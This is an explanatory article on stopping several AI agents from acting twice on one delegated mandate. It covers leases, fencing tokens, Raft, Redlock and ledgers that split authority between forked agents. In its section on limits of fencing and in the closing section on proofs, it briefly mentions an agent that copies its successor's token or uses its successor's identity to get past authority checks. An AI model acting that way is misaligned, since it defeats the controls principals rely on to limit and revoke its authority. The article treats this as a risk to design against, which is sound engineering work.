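# Preventing several AI agents from acting at once on the same delegated mandate

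## How one mandate comes to be acted on by several agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. Agents send email, move money, edit files and change server settings, usually on behalf of a person or organisation called the *principal*. The *mandate* is the task the principal delegates, together with the authority to act on it within stated limits. A mandate normally calls for one set of effects, however many agents work on it. Problems arise when several agents each produce those effects, or when their effects are incompatible. Distributed computing, the study of programs that run on several machines and coordinate by exchanging messages, has dealt with the same problem among ordinary programs for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from that field.

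Suppose a firm asks its agent to refund a customer $400. The agent looks up the order and then stops sending signals to the firm's *orchestrator*, the software that assigns work to agents, monitors them and replaces them. After several minutes, the orchestrator starts a second agent with the same instructions, and that agent issues the refund. But the first agent is still running and waiting for a slow reply from the model. When the reply arrives, it issues the refund too, so the customer receives $800. Each agent followed its instructions, and a person reading either agent's log alone would find nothing wrong.

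### Routes to several acting agents

A second agent can appear because of a false alarm, but sometimes the principal wants several agents. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder, and if two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control system Git forced the second to pick another. This worked while the job consisted of hundreds of separate failing tests. But compiling the Linux kernel was one giant task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

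Operators also keep spare copies of a program running so that one can take over if another fails. Without a rule, all of the copies would do the job. The usual rule is *leader election*, in which the processes agree on one that may act. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a cluster of machines, uses it for its own components. *KEP-4355*, a Kubernetes design proposal, allows only one copy of a new controller to be active at a time so that the copies don't interfere with each other.

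Failover means handing work to a replacement after a failure, but an orchestrator rarely has direct evidence of a failure and must infer it from an agent's silence. Kleppmann (2016), in a critique of a locking algorithm, calls a timeout just a guess that something is wrong, because the other machine may be down, but the network may also be slow or the local clock off. Status labels in finished products can mislead too. In *Subagent is stuck immediately in Stopped state*, Alan complained that the coding tool Cursor showed his subagents (helpers that a main agent starts) as stopped. Alan was told that the label was in most cases a display fault, that the subagent was usually still working, and that interrupting it could spawn a duplicate. If an old agent and its replacement both carry on, the result is a *split brain*, a fault in which two parts of a system each act as though they were in charge.

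A retry can have the same result even when no agent fails. Suppose an agent sends a payment request and gets no answer. Li (2026) explains in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that this silence can mean several things. The service may never have carried out the request, or it may have done so but the acknowledgement was lost. The request may also still be *in flight*, meaning it has been sent and has not yet taken effect, but still could. The agent therefore risks a second charge if it resends the request and risks leaving the payment unmade if it gives up.

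*Checkpoint restore* returns an agent to an earlier saved state but does not undo what the agent did in the outside world. An agent restored to a moment before a payment has no record of having paid, so it may pay again, and the bank could not tell this from two agents each paying once. Several processes can also act on the same mandate at once. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested workflows that pause for human approval and found that when several processes resumed the same paused workflow at once, each could carry out an action that the approval should have allowed only once. The agent framework OpenClaw guards against part of this. It automatically resumes interrupted subagents after a restart, but if the previous process died without warning, it does so only where no newer run owns the session.

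Finally, a principal can give the same job to separate tools that share no orchestrator. For example, a bookkeeper might ask the assistant in the accounting package to pay the overdue invoices, and later give the same list to a general-purpose agent with access to the company's bank account. Both instructions are valid, but neither tool has any record of the other, so the duplication first shows up at the bank, when both sets of payments arrive.

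### Duplicates, conflicts and late actions

A *duplicate action* is a repeat of an intended effect, such as the second $400 refund. It remains a duplicate even if it is later reversed. Li, for example, counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds one of the charges, because the customer still paid twice in the meantime.

*Conflicting actions* are actions by different agents that together produce a result no single agent would have produced alone. For example, one agent answers a customer's complaint by refunding the $400 while another ships a replacement, so the customer gets both when either would have settled the complaint.

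Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, recorded a less obvious conflict on a live Kubernetes cluster. One agent was told to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its software. Another was preparing a canary release, a small extra copy of one service that would later take a share of live traffic, and was told to use whatever version that service was running. The repair agent listed the services before the canary existed. The other agent read the faulty version 4.5 seconds into the run and created the canary from it at 6.1 seconds. At 8.2 seconds the repair agent fixed the services on its list, which did not include the canary. Both agents reported success, but the canary was left on the faulty version. If the two tasks had run one after the other, in either order, the canary would have ended up on the good version.

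An agent that has been replaced may still act, and this can do harm even if it duplicates nothing. Suppose the firm learns that the customer sent back only part of the order, lowers the refund from $400 to $150 and gives the corrected mandate to a new agent. If the old agent then pays $400, it has acted on an instruction that the firm had withdrawn. Shutting down the old agent does not fully solve this, because a request it has already sent can take effect after it stops. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists this case alongside that of a paused worker that resumes after its claim on the work has expired.

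The original $400 case is both a duplicate and an action by a replaced agent, so the categories overlap, but they need different remedies. An *idempotency key* is an identifier that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiving service carries it out at most once. It stops the second refund if both agents use the same key, but it allows both the refund and the replacement parcel, because they are different requests with different keys. A *fencing token*, or *epoch*, is a number that rises each time authority changes hands, so that a service can refuse requests from earlier holders. It stops the withdrawn $400 payment, but the current holder can still send its own payment twice.

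### Exclusive work and exclusive authority

"Only one agent at a time" can mean that no other agent is doing the same work (*exclusive work*), or that the services concerned accept actions under the mandate from at most one agent at any time (*exclusive authority*). Carlini's text files provided exclusive work by reserving tasks, but they did not limit whose changes the shared repository accepted.

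The common tool for exclusive work is a *lease*, a claim on work or a resource that lapses unless the holder renews it in time. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a lease determines only when the controlling software may give the work to someone else, not whose write the target should accept. Kubernetes elects its leaders by lease, and the documentation of its election library, *leaderelection* (2024), warns that the implementation does not guarantee a single acting leader.

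Exclusive authority needs a check where actions take effect. A *gateway* is a component that every consequential action must pass through and that can refuse it. In the refund case, a gateway in front of the payment provider could allow the second agent's refund and block the first agent's, even if the first agent was never told it had been replaced. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends the same arrangement for laboratory equipment and services. Read-only investigations may run at the same time, but conflicting changes need arbitration at the boundary where the system executes them.

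How much protection a principal needs depends on how much harm a failure would do. Kleppmann separates locks that serve efficiency from locks that serve correctness. If an efficiency lock fails, two machines do the same computation and the bill goes up by a few cents, whereas failure of a correctness lock may lead to a corrupted file or the wrong dose of a drug. He recommends a simple lock, openly described as approximate, for efficiency and fencing tokens for correctness.

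Duplicate reading and drafting usually do little harm. If two agents read the same order or draft the same reply, they waste some computing time, and the firm can throw one draft away. The trouble begins when an agent sends the draft. A payment moves money, nobody can unsend an email, and a command to deploy software to live servers typically starts a new run each time an agent issues it. The firm needs to give one agent exclusive authority over such actions, because they will already have taken effect by the time anyone notices the overlap.

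Lyu and colleagues point out that overwriting a setting twice with the same value leaves that value in place, whereas creating an entry twice leaves two entries. But repeating an overwrite is harmless only if nobody has changed the setting in between. A replaced agent that repeats an old overwrite an hour later wipes out its successor's work. Reads can cause problems too, as in the canary failure, which began with a read that went out of date. Dividing up the writes would not have prevented that failure, because one agent only repaired existing services and the other only created a new one.

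### Safety and liveness

A principal wants any scheme of this kind to ensure that two agents never act at once and that some agent eventually acts. In computer science, the first is a *safety* property (nothing bad ever happens) and the second is a *liveness* property (something good eventually happens). Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction in a 1977 paper, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave a formal definition of liveness, in which a run of a program is an infinite sequence of states and a property is a set of runs.

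- P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is some finite opening part σᵢ such that σᵢβ lies outside P for every continuation β. Once the bad thing has happened, nothing afterwards can repair it.
- P is a liveness property if, for every finite opening part α, there is some continuation β such that αβ lies in P. However long the good thing has failed to happen, it still can.

"At most one refund goes out" is a safety property, because no later event can remove a second refund from the history. "The customer eventually gets a refund" is a liveness property. A system that never pays anyone satisfies the first but not the second, so both are needed. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and "exactly one refund" combines "at most one" with "at least one". Khan makes the same division when specifying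 how agent frameworks should resume work. As a safety rule, "exactly once" means only "at most once", so a separate liveness obligation has to require "at least once".

Pursuing safety (never issuing a second refund) can mean giving up liveness (eventually issuing the first), and vice versa. An orchestrator that never replaces a silent agent will not cause a second refund, but if the agent has crashed, the customer waits forever. An orchestrator that replaces every agent after ten seconds of silence will nearly always get a refund out, but will occasionally send two. *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, by Gilbert and Lynch, describes this as a general limit: an unreliable distributed system cannot guarantee both safety and liveness. The proof concerns a value stored on several servers. A server that has lost contact with the rest cannot tell, however long it waits, whether the others have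 accepted a new value. It can answer and risk being wrong, or it can stay silent. An orchestrator that has not heard from its first agent and cannot check with the payment provider faces much the same choice.

The limit applies to systems in which messages can be late or lost. Both properties are attainable if every message arrives within a known time and every process runs at a known speed. In normal operation agents respond and no choice is needed, so the designer only has to decide which property to give up during a fault. It is usually better to delay a payment than to risk making it twice, but an urgent page to an on-call engineer is better sent twice than not at all.

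### What language models add

Ordinary programs run into all of these difficulties too, but the timing is worse with language models. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on concurrency in multi-agent systems, note that a model reasons for seconds to minutes, while its actions take milliseconds. Anything the agent has read can go out of date while it reasons. In their example, one coding agent reads a file and starts writing a program that calls a function in it, and a second agent meanwhile renames the function. Each agent does its own task properly, but the combined program breaks. Lyu and colleagues add that tasks can last hours or even days, so an agent that locks everything it touches until it finishes may hold up all the others for that long.

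Slow reasoning also makes a failed agent harder to recognise. By default, the core components of Kubernetes allow a takeover after 15 seconds without a renewed lease, and a model can easily think for longer than that. The program around the model can keep renewing the lease while the model thinks, but the renewals show only that this program is running, not that the refund is making progress.

The other difficulty is that a repeated request may not match the original. Services rely on that match to detect duplicates, but Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACRFence* that language-model agents compose the request afresh each time. In their example, an agent transfers $500 under a reference number it generated, crashes, returns to a checkpoint from before the transfer and generates a different number. The bank treats the second transfer as a new payment, and the recipient gets $1,000.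 Setting the model's randomness to zero does not reliably prevent this, because rounding differences in the processors can still change the output. Two separate agents working on one refund are even less likely to generate the same reference number.

An agent that uses a language model can at least check whether a refund has already gone out before issuing another. Li shows that this works when the earlier refund is visible, but that the check finds nothing while the request is still being processed. A key that comes from outside the model is therefore safer. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises that an orchestrator delegating a subtask should pass down the parent workflow's key or one derived from it by a fixed rule. Both refund agents would then send the same key, even if they worded the request differently. Services that follow the convention of the payment company Stripe reject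 a repeated key if the request's details have changed, so the second agent would get an error message and the customer would receive a single refund of $400.

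## What theory guarantees about leader election, leases and fencing tokens

Deciding which of several processes may act is a case of *consensus*, the problem of getting separate processes to agree on one value. In the refund example, the value is the name of the agent that may pay. Consensus is straightforward if no machine fails and every message arrives. The theory covers processes that may stop without warning, and its answers depend on what the designer assumes about timing.

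### Silent processes and slow ones

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, asked whether processes can be sure of reaching agreement if one of them might crash. In their model, the network eventually delivers every message exactly once, but there is no limit on how long a message takes or how slowly a process runs. The processes also have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use timeouts. Under these conditions, a process waiting for an answer cannot tell, however long it waits, whether the other process has stopped or is only slow.

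Each process in the model starts with a 0 or a 1 and follows fixed rules. No two processes may decide on different values, and both values must be possible outcomes, which excludes a protocol that always picks 0. Fischer and colleagues proved that every such protocol has at least one run in which no process ever decides.

The proof calls a state of the whole system *bivalent* if both outcomes are still reachable from it, and it has two steps.

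1. Some starting state is bivalent. Suppose instead that every starting state led to a fixed outcome. Arrange the starting states in a chain in which neighbours differ only in one process's input. Somewhere along the chain, a state that leads to 0 sits next to one that leads to 1. If the process whose input differs stays silent, the others have exactly the same information in both states, so they must reach the same decision in both, which is a contradiction.
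2. From any bivalent state, the system can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, and still be in a bivalent state. If it could not, the outcome would depend on a single step by one process. That process might go silent at that very moment, and the others would then have to decide without knowing whether it had taken the step.

Repeating the second step forever produces a run in which every process keeps working and every message arrives, but no process decides. The protocol fails to finish because it has to allow for a crash that might have happened, even though none did.

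The theorem therefore rules out guaranteed liveness. It does not rule out a protocol that never produces two different decisions, or imply that undecided runs are common. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result does not prevent practical solutions. They suggested more realistic timing assumptions, or protocols that finish only with probability 1. They also gave a protocol that always finishes if a majority of the processes are working at the start and none dies later.

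Most working systems use clocks only to make progress, not to guarantee safety. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes Google's lock service, which relies on Paxos, a consensus protocol that stays safe without timing assumptions and needs clocks only for liveness. A badly chosen timeout in such a system can cause an unnecessary election, but it cannot make two candidates win the same one.

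### Majority voting

*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes Raft, a consensus algorithm that many databases use. Raft divides time into numbered *terms*, each of which begins with an election. A server that receives no messages from the leader for a set time raises its term number, votes for itself and requests votes from the other servers. Each server votes for at most one candidate per term, and it stores its vote on disk before replying so that it cannot vote again in the same term after a restart. To win, a candidate needs votes from a majority of all the servers in the cluster, counting those it cannot reach.

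Two candidates cannot win the same term if a win takes more than half the votes and each server votes at most once per term. In a cluster of five, a majority is three. Two separate groups of three would need six servers, so any two majorities share at least one server, which would have to vote twice for both candidates to win. The same argument works for clusters of any size.

Suppose a firm runs its orchestrator on five servers, A to E, and A leads in term 7. A network fault then cuts A and B off from C, D and E. C stops hearing from A, starts term 8 and wins with votes from C, D and E. A and B have only two votes between them, so they cannot elect a new leader. If A had stayed connected to two other servers, the remaining two could have called elections indefinitely without winning one. An even split of a four-server cluster would leave neither side with a majority, which is one reason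 clusters usually have an odd number of members.

Votes can also split when several servers become candidates at once. The term then ends without a leader, and in principle this could repeat forever, much like the undecided run in the impossibility proof. Raft makes repeated split votes unlikely by having each server wait a random time, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds, before it stands for election.

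This rule allows only one leader per term, but leaders of different terms can still run at the same time. After the network fault, A has received no message about term 8, so it still acts as the leader of term 7. This does little damage to new records within the cluster, because an entry counts only once three servers have stored it, and A can reach only two. Once the network recovers, any message with term number 8 makes A step down.

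But A can still answer questions from its own outdated copy. If A reports that nobody has issued the $400 refund, an agent relying on this answer may issue it again. A could also send a request to a payment provider, which takes no part in the election and has no record of its terms.

*LeaseGuard* (Davis, Demirbas and Deng, 2025) reports that leadership changes are common at scale. MongoDB's public database service runs about 200,000 Raft clusters, and half of them hold an election in a given week. About half of these elections accompany routine maintenance, and the rest are unplanned. In Raft's original design, the leader avoids stale answers by exchanging messages with a majority of servers before each reply. This slows replies and confirms only that the leader was still in charge when the others responded. A faster approach is to give the leader a period during which no other server can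 take over.

### Leases and clock error

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced this approach for workstations that kept local copies of files from a shared server. The server would not let anyone change a file until each leaseholder had agreed or its lease had expired. An unreachable workstation could therefore delay a change only until its lease expired.

The server and the workstation holding the lease measure its period on different clocks. If the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, the server may treat the lease as over while the holder is still using it. The opposite errors make the holder stop too early, which adds some messages but causes no overlap. Gray and Cheriton mostly assume clocks synchronised to within a small allowance, which they subtract from the holder's term along with the time the lease takes to arrive. But they add that a known bound on clock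 drift is enough, in which case the server can state the lease as a duration.

A safe stopping time follows from that bound. Suppose each clock advances by between 1 − r and 1 + r seconds during one real second. The lock service grants a lease of L seconds, and the holder plans to stop after H seconds on its own clock.

- If the lock service's clock runs as fast as possible, L seconds pass on it in L/(1 + r) real seconds. This is the earliest moment at which the service could give the lease to someone else.
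- If the holder's clock runs as slowly as possible, H seconds on it take H/(1 − r) real seconds. This is the latest moment at which the holder could still be acting.

The holder must stop before the service can reassign the lease, so H/(1 − r) ≤ L/(1 + r), which gives

H ≤ L(1 − r)/(1 + r).

With L = 60 and r = 0.01, H is 60 × 0.99/1.01, or about 58.8 seconds. In the worst case both limits fall at about 59.4 real seconds. If the clocks could be wrong by 10%, the holder would have to stop after 49.1 seconds.

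The holder must start counting when it sends its request. The lock service cannot grant the lease until the request arrives, so its countdown starts later than the holder's. Suppose the request takes three seconds to arrive and the reply takes two. If the service's clock runs fast, the lease could end 62.4 real seconds after the request was sent. A holder that counted from the reply could continue until 64.4 seconds, so two holders might act at once for two seconds. A holder that counts from the request stops by 59.4 seconds, however long the reply takes.

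Trencséni (2026), in *PaxosLease Revisited*, states the same inequality and proves the arithmetic with a proof checker. Production systems use similar rules. In the TiKV database, a leader's lease starts when the leader sends its heartbeat, and the system divides the lease period by a bound on clock drift.

Trencséni also combines leases with majority voting, so that the lock service does not depend on one machine. A process holds the lease if a majority of servers accept its request, and each of these servers then refuses requests from other processes until its own timer runs out. No other process can win a majority while these servers are refusing, because any majority would include at least one of them.

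However, a server that crashes loses its record of what it accepted, so after a restart it must stay out of all lease decisions for at least as long as an owner could still be active. A model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach, confirmed this. When the waiting period was one time unit shorter than the owner's lease, it found a sequence of events that produced two owners. The original 2012 protocol could also produce two owners because its servers let a new request with a higher number replace another owner's live lease.

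Mistakes like these are common in practice. Davis and colleagues note that HashiCorp's version of Raft could return stale data because a new leader did not know about its predecessor's lease, and that etcd, a widely used coordination store, miscalculated lease timeouts. Users had reported the HashiCorp bug in 2016 and the etcd bug in 2024, and both were still open when the paper appeared. The formula protects a system only if the surrounding code meets the formula's assumptions.

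A lease reduces liveness somewhat even if the code is correct. If an agent crashes just after receiving a 60-second lease, its replacement may have to wait the full minute. A shorter lease reduces the wait but requires more frequent renewal, so a brief network problem is more likely to interrupt a healthy agent. Gray and Cheriton found that about ten seconds suited their file servers. Automatic renewal can also let an agent keep a lease it can no longer use. Davis and colleagues describe leaders that continue to renew although a disk failure stops them from writing. Their design avoids this by treating each successfully stored log entry as the renewal. An orchestrator could likewise require evidence of progress before renewing an agent's lease.

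A holder that cannot renew its lease must also stop in time. In Chubby, a client whose local timer has run out cannot determine whether the service has ended its session. The client software blocks further calls from the application and tries to restore contact within a grace period, 45 seconds by default. If it succeeds, work continues. Otherwise, the application gets an error.

### Pauses and delays after the last check

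The formula gives the time by which a holder must stop acting, but it cannot prevent a program that pauses from acting after that time. Suppose both clocks are accurate, and the first refund agent holds a 60-second lease and checks its clock before paying.

| Seconds after the lease request | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The first agent requests a lease, and the lock service grants it almost at once. |
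| 57 | The agent's program checks its clock, finds 1.8 seconds left and prepares to send the refund. |
| 57.1 | The operating system pauses the program. |
| 60 | The lease runs out, and the lock service grants a new one to the second agent. |
| 62 | The second agent issues the $400 refund. |
| 75 | The first program resumes at its next instruction, which sends another $400. |

Checking again just before sending does not solve the problem, because the program can pause between the check and the send. Kleppmann lists several causes of these pauses. Some programming languages stop a program while they reclaim memory, usually for a moment but occasionally for minutes. A program may also wait for a slow disk or for other programs on the same machine, or an operator may suspend it by accident. Kleppmann notes that HBase, a distributed database, once had this problem.

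A network delay can have the same effect even if the program never pauses. The program may send the refund at 57.1 seconds, well within its lease, and the request may arrive a minute later. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network held packets for about 90 seconds. A language-model agent lengthens the gap if its program checks the lease before asking the model to compose the payment. Checking after the model has finished shortens the gap, but some time always passes between the check and the moment the payment provider acts.

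Since the sender cannot close this interval, the receiver has to reject requests that arrive too late.

### Fencing tokens

Burrows describes such a check in Chubby. Every lock has a generation number, which rises each time the lock passes from free to held. A holder can ask for a *sequencer*, a short string containing the lock's name, its mode (exclusive or shared) and its generation number. The holder sends the sequencer with its requests to other servers, such as a file server, which should refuse any request whose sequencer is no longer valid. In a simpler version, the holder sends only the generation number, and the file server needs one added line of code to reject requests with a number lower than the current one.

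Kleppmann presents the simpler version under the name of fencing tokens, with holders 33 and 34 as his example. The procedure is as follows.

1. The first client acquires the lease, and the lock service gives it the number 33.
2. The first client pauses, and its lease runs out.
3. The second client acquires the lease and receives the number 34.
4. The second client sends a write with the number 34. The storage server has seen no higher number, so it accepts the write and records 34.
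5. The first client resumes and sends its write with the number 33. The server compares 33 with 34 and refuses.

The server stores the highest token h that it has accepted. When a request arrives with token t, the server refuses it if t < h. Otherwise, it sets h to t and carries out the request. The tokens on accepted requests therefore never decrease, whatever the clocks, the network or the clients do. This guarantee is stronger than a lease's because it does not depend on timing.

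The server has to compare the token and perform the action as one indivisible step. Otherwise, a request with token 33 could pass the comparison, wait while a request with token 34 went through, and then take effect. The server must also accept a token equal to the highest it has seen, since a holder may need to send several requests. The sample code in *Distributed Lock Manager*, a programming tutorial, rejects equal tokens, so each holder gets only one access. As the tutorial warns, the lock service must save its counter to disk before issuing a number. If the counter returned to zero after a crash, new holders would receive numbers that old holders already had.

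### The gap before the new holder's first request

The rule does not stop every late write. A server that stores only the highest token it has received has no record of 34 until a request with that number arrives, even if the lock service has already issued it. If steps 4 and 5 happen in the opposite order, the first client's late write reaches the server while 33 is still the highest number on record, so the server accepts it. The server then also accepts the second client's request with 34.

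In the refund example, both payments went out, for a total of $800, even though the tokens arrived in rising order as the rule requires. With a file, the result may be a lost update. If the second client read the file before the first client's late write and then saves its own version, it overwrites a change it never saw.

*Distributed Lock Manager* unintentionally shows that a fencing token doesn't block a client with an expired lease until the database has received a newer token. The text describes a client that pauses for five time units while holding a three-unit lease, after which the database rejects the client's old token because it had already received a newer one. In the program's printed output, however, the database accepts the old token two units after the lease expired. The second client never obtained the lock in that run, so the database had no newer token for comparison.

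The gap closes if news of the change reaches the resource before the new holder starts work. Burrows describes two ways for a server to check a sequencer. The server can compare it with the most recent sequencer it has observed, which leaves the gap open, or with its local copy of Chubby's records. Chubby delays any change to those records until every client with a local copy has discarded the copy or let its permission to use it expire. The second check is therefore up to date, but it requires a connection to the lock service and again relies on clocks when a client is unreachable.

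Another solution is for the new holder to start by sending an empty request carrying token 34. Once the server has recorded this number, it refuses all requests carrying 33. The new holder should then read the current state, including anything the previous holder completed with 33, before deciding whether to act. If it reads the state before raising the number, it may miss a write that arrives in between.

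Raft gets this effect from the election itself. A candidate's request for votes carries the new term number, and the servers that vote for it record that number. By the time the candidate wins, and before it writes anything as leader, a majority of the cluster will already refuse the old leader's entries. This works because the servers that elect the leader also store the data. A payment provider outside the cluster does not vote, so it does not learn the new term number from the election.

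If a mandate involves several services, each of them needs the new fencing token. A bank that has recorded token 34 will refuse a payment request with token 33, but an email server that has received only token 33 will still send the old holder's message.

### The Redlock dispute

The best-known argument about these mechanisms concerns Redlock, a locking algorithm for the in-memory database Redis. A client requests the same lock, with an expiry time, from several independent Redis servers, typically five, and holds it if a majority grant it soon enough. Kleppmann published his critique of Redlock in February 2016, and its designer, Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes online as antirez (2016), replied the next day.

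Kleppmann argues that Redlock can grant the lock to two clients if a clock is unreliable. Suppose the first client obtains the lock from servers A, B and C but cannot reach D and E. C's clock then jumps forward, so the lock on C expires early. The second client can now obtain the lock from C, D and E. Both clients have a majority because C has accepted each of them in turn. This danger was realistic at the time because Redis measured expiry with a system clock that an administrator or a synchronisation program could change suddenly.

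His other main objection is that Redlock produces no fencing tokens. It labels each lock with a random value, which does not show which of two locks is newer. A counter kept on one server would be lost if that server failed, and counters on several servers could get out of sync. Keeping them in sync would probably take a consensus algorithm, which could manage the lock directly.

antirez directs his strongest reply at fencing itself. People need distributed locks most when they have no other control over the resource, for example when a program calls an outside service or moves a physical object. If the resource can check tokens and refuse conflicting requests, he asks, why does the client need a lock with strong guarantees at all? A weak lock that usually prevents wasted work would be enough. And if the resource cannot check tokens, every lock that expires has the paused-holder problem,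 whichever algorithm grants it.

He also argues that a resource can use Redlock's random values without ordering them. A client first writes its value into the resource, and later makes its change only if no other client has overwritten that value. This is similar to the empty request that closes the gap in fencing, and it protects a file from lost updates. But the order of holders matters when a principal has replaced a mandate. A paused agent with the withdrawn $400 instruction could wake up, write its random value over its successor's and pay. With ordered tokens, the resource would refuse the paused agent's 33 because it is older than its successor's 34.

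According to antirez, Redlock's only timing requirement is that processes can measure elapsed time with a limited error, such as five seconds give or take 10%. He accepted that Redis should switch to a clock that never jumps. He also corrected one of Kleppmann's examples, in which a client pauses while the servers' replies are on their way and later treats an expired lock as valid. Redlock reads the time before and after acquiring the lock, so the client would notice the delay and discard the lock. Only a pause after the second reading can lead the client to use an expired lock, and that problem affects all expiring locks. In an update, Kleppmann acknowledged that the reply made some good points but kept his conclusions.

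Trencséni's proof shows that majority-based leases can be safe if clock error has a known limit, but Redlock loses its safety guarantee when clock error exceeds that limit. A bad clock can also make a consensus-based lock service expire a lock too early. However, the service still records a single current holder and issues increasing fencing tokens, so a resource that checks the tokens can reject requests from the old holder. Kleppmann's advice to use such a service with fencing tokens is therefore better where a second action would do real harm.

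The objection that the lock is unnecessary if the resource checks tokens is less convincing. The resource only has to compare two numbers, not decide which agent should be working, and it relies on the lock service to issue those numbers in the right order. But the objection does raise a case that neither side can fully solve, an outside service that cannot check anything. The lock then guarantees mutual exclusion only for a limited time after a client acquires it, according to the documentation for Valkey, a successor project to Redis.

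### Limits of fencing

Fencing works only if the protected resource checks the token. Chubby's locks are advisory, so holding one neither gives a process access to a file nor prevents others from using it. Burrows explains that the locks often protected resources in other services, which would have needed extensive changes to enforce them. A firm faces the same obstacle with a bank or an email provider whose software it cannot modify. It can put a gateway in front of such a service, but an agent with its own password for the service could bypass the gateway.

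Chubby offered a *lock-delay* for servers that could not check sequencers. If a lock holder failed or became unreachable, the service kept the lock unavailable for up to a minute, so that most late requests would arrive before another client could acquire it. Burrows calls this imperfect, and GitHub's 90-second delay would have exceeded it. A longer lock-delay allows for later requests but makes the customer wait longer for a refund.

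A valid fencing token does not show that the requested action is right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats the current epoch as permission to have a request evaluated, and the request must still pass the usual checks. The theory assumes that processes fail by stopping or running slowly. It does not cover an agent that copies its successor's token from a shared log and uses it in its own request, so the software around the agent must prevent it from accessing tokens.

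A fencing token can stop a request only before the resource accepts it. If the bank accepted a refund from the holder of token 33 one second before it received token 34, token 34 cannot undo that refund. The new holder can at best find the payment, if it is already visible, and avoid making another.

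## Formal models of dividing or handing over one grant of authority

A fencing token identifies the current holder of a mandate but does not record how much of the mandate is left. The basic scheme also allows only one successor at a time, whereas an orchestrator may copy an agent, split its task among several new agents or restore an earlier version of it. Several papers from 2026 model these cases, and two of them treat authority as a fixed total that can move between agents.

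### How copying doubles a budget

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) starts with an agent that may make payments, spend at most 100 units and occupy one slot on the production system. The agent produces two modified copies of itself. An evaluator checks each copy separately, correctly finds its changes harmless and gives it the original's grant. Because nobody checks the total, the copies can together spend 200 units, and they occupy two slots.

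Copies can also combine their permissions. If one copy is allowed to read sensitive data and the other is allowed to send messages outside the firm, together they can send the data out, which nobody authorised. Zhu and Wang therefore have the gateway check each complete action, including its data and destination, against the authority of a single agent.

In their model, each version of an agent is a *generation* with its own sequence number, which is never reused. A *ledger*, a database outside the agents' control, records which generations are active and what each may still spend. Suppose the principal grants B units, all generations together have spent c, and active generation i may still spend bᵢ. The ledger accepts a change only if

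c + b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B.

In the example, B is 100, c is 0 and each copy would receive 100. The left side comes to 200, so the ledger refuses.

### Replacement, forking and rollback

*Replacement* retires one generation and activates its successor. If the orchestrator does this in two separate steps, it can crash between them. If it has activated the new agent but not yet retired the old one, both can submit payments until the orchestrator recovers and finishes the replacement. If it retires the old agent first, a crash leaves no agent able to pay, which is safe but keeps the customer waiting.

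Zhu and Wang avoid both outcomes by writing the two changes in a single database commit, so after a crash the ledger contains either both changes or neither. Before the commit, the ledger reserves the old agent's remaining authority and blocks new spending by that agent, so the amount to be transferred cannot change.

The ledger also puts new payments and handovers in a single order, so only the old agent can make new payments before a handover and only the new agent can make them after it. A service that stores only the highest fencing token it has received can still accept the old agent's requests until the new agent sends its first one. The gateway prevents this by looking up the current holder. However, a payment that the gateway accepted before the handover may still complete afterwards.

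A *fork* retires one agent and activates two or more children, again in a single commit. The children divide what the parent had left, and their shares cannot add up to more than that. The parent keeps nothing, so it cannot spend alongside them.

The prototype divides permissions as well as money, because dividing the money alone does not prevent duplicate payments. If a parent agent with $1,000 left gives each of two children $500, both can pay the same $400 refund without exceeding their budgets. To prevent this, no two active agents may hold the same permission. If the permission is as specific as "refund this order", only one child can issue that refund, but if it is as broad as "issue refunds", one child has to handle them all.

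*Rollback* starts a new generation from an earlier version's code. The new generation gets a new sequence number and needs fresh approval. It receives only what its immediate predecessor had left, so rollback does not restore money already spent. The following sequence applies these rules to a grant of 100 units.

| Event | Total spent | What each active agent may still spend |
|---|---|---|
| The principal authorises agent A. | 0 | A: 100 |
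| A spends 25. | 25 | A: 75 |
| A forks into B and C. | 25 | B: 45, C: 30 |
| B spends 40. | 65 | B: 5, C: 30 |
| The firm replaces B with D, which runs A's original code. | 65 | D: 5, C: 30 |

The figures in every row add up to 100. If D had received A's original grant along with A's code, it could have spent another 100.

The principal can also revoke the authority of an agent and all its descendants together. Each generation's record lists its ancestors, and the gateway refuses new actions by any agent with a revoked ancestor. If a descendant was offline during the revocation, the gateway refuses its next request even if the descendant never received notice of the change. Ordinary replacement does not revoke descendants, because that would disable the successor too.

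### What the proofs and tests cover

Zhu and Wang prove that, under ten assumptions, total authority never exceeds the grant and an old agent and its replacement can never both make new payments. The assumptions require every consequential action to pass through the gateway, and the ledger to save its records permanently and apply each change completely or not at all. The ledger must also completely record each agent's ancestry, and the system must reliably identify whoever makes a request. The prototype does not authenticate callers, so a deployed system would have to add protection against an agent using its successor's identity.

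They also tested the prototype on 32 prepared cases with known answers. They ran each case twice, sending the commands to the same ledger in two formats, and all 64 replays gave the expected answer. But a simpler rule that checks each successor separately, and so allows the 100-to-200 failure, still got 29 of the 32 cases right. Most of the cases involve changes to a single agent, so the overall score is weak evidence of protection against copying, and the three cases the simpler rule missed are more informative.

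The crash test stopped the program at 16 points while it was saving one replacement to disk. The program recovered the state before the replacement 12 times and the state after it 4 times, and never left both agents active or both inactive. This supports the single-commit design on one machine. The test did not cover a ledger spread over several servers, which would need a consensus protocol.

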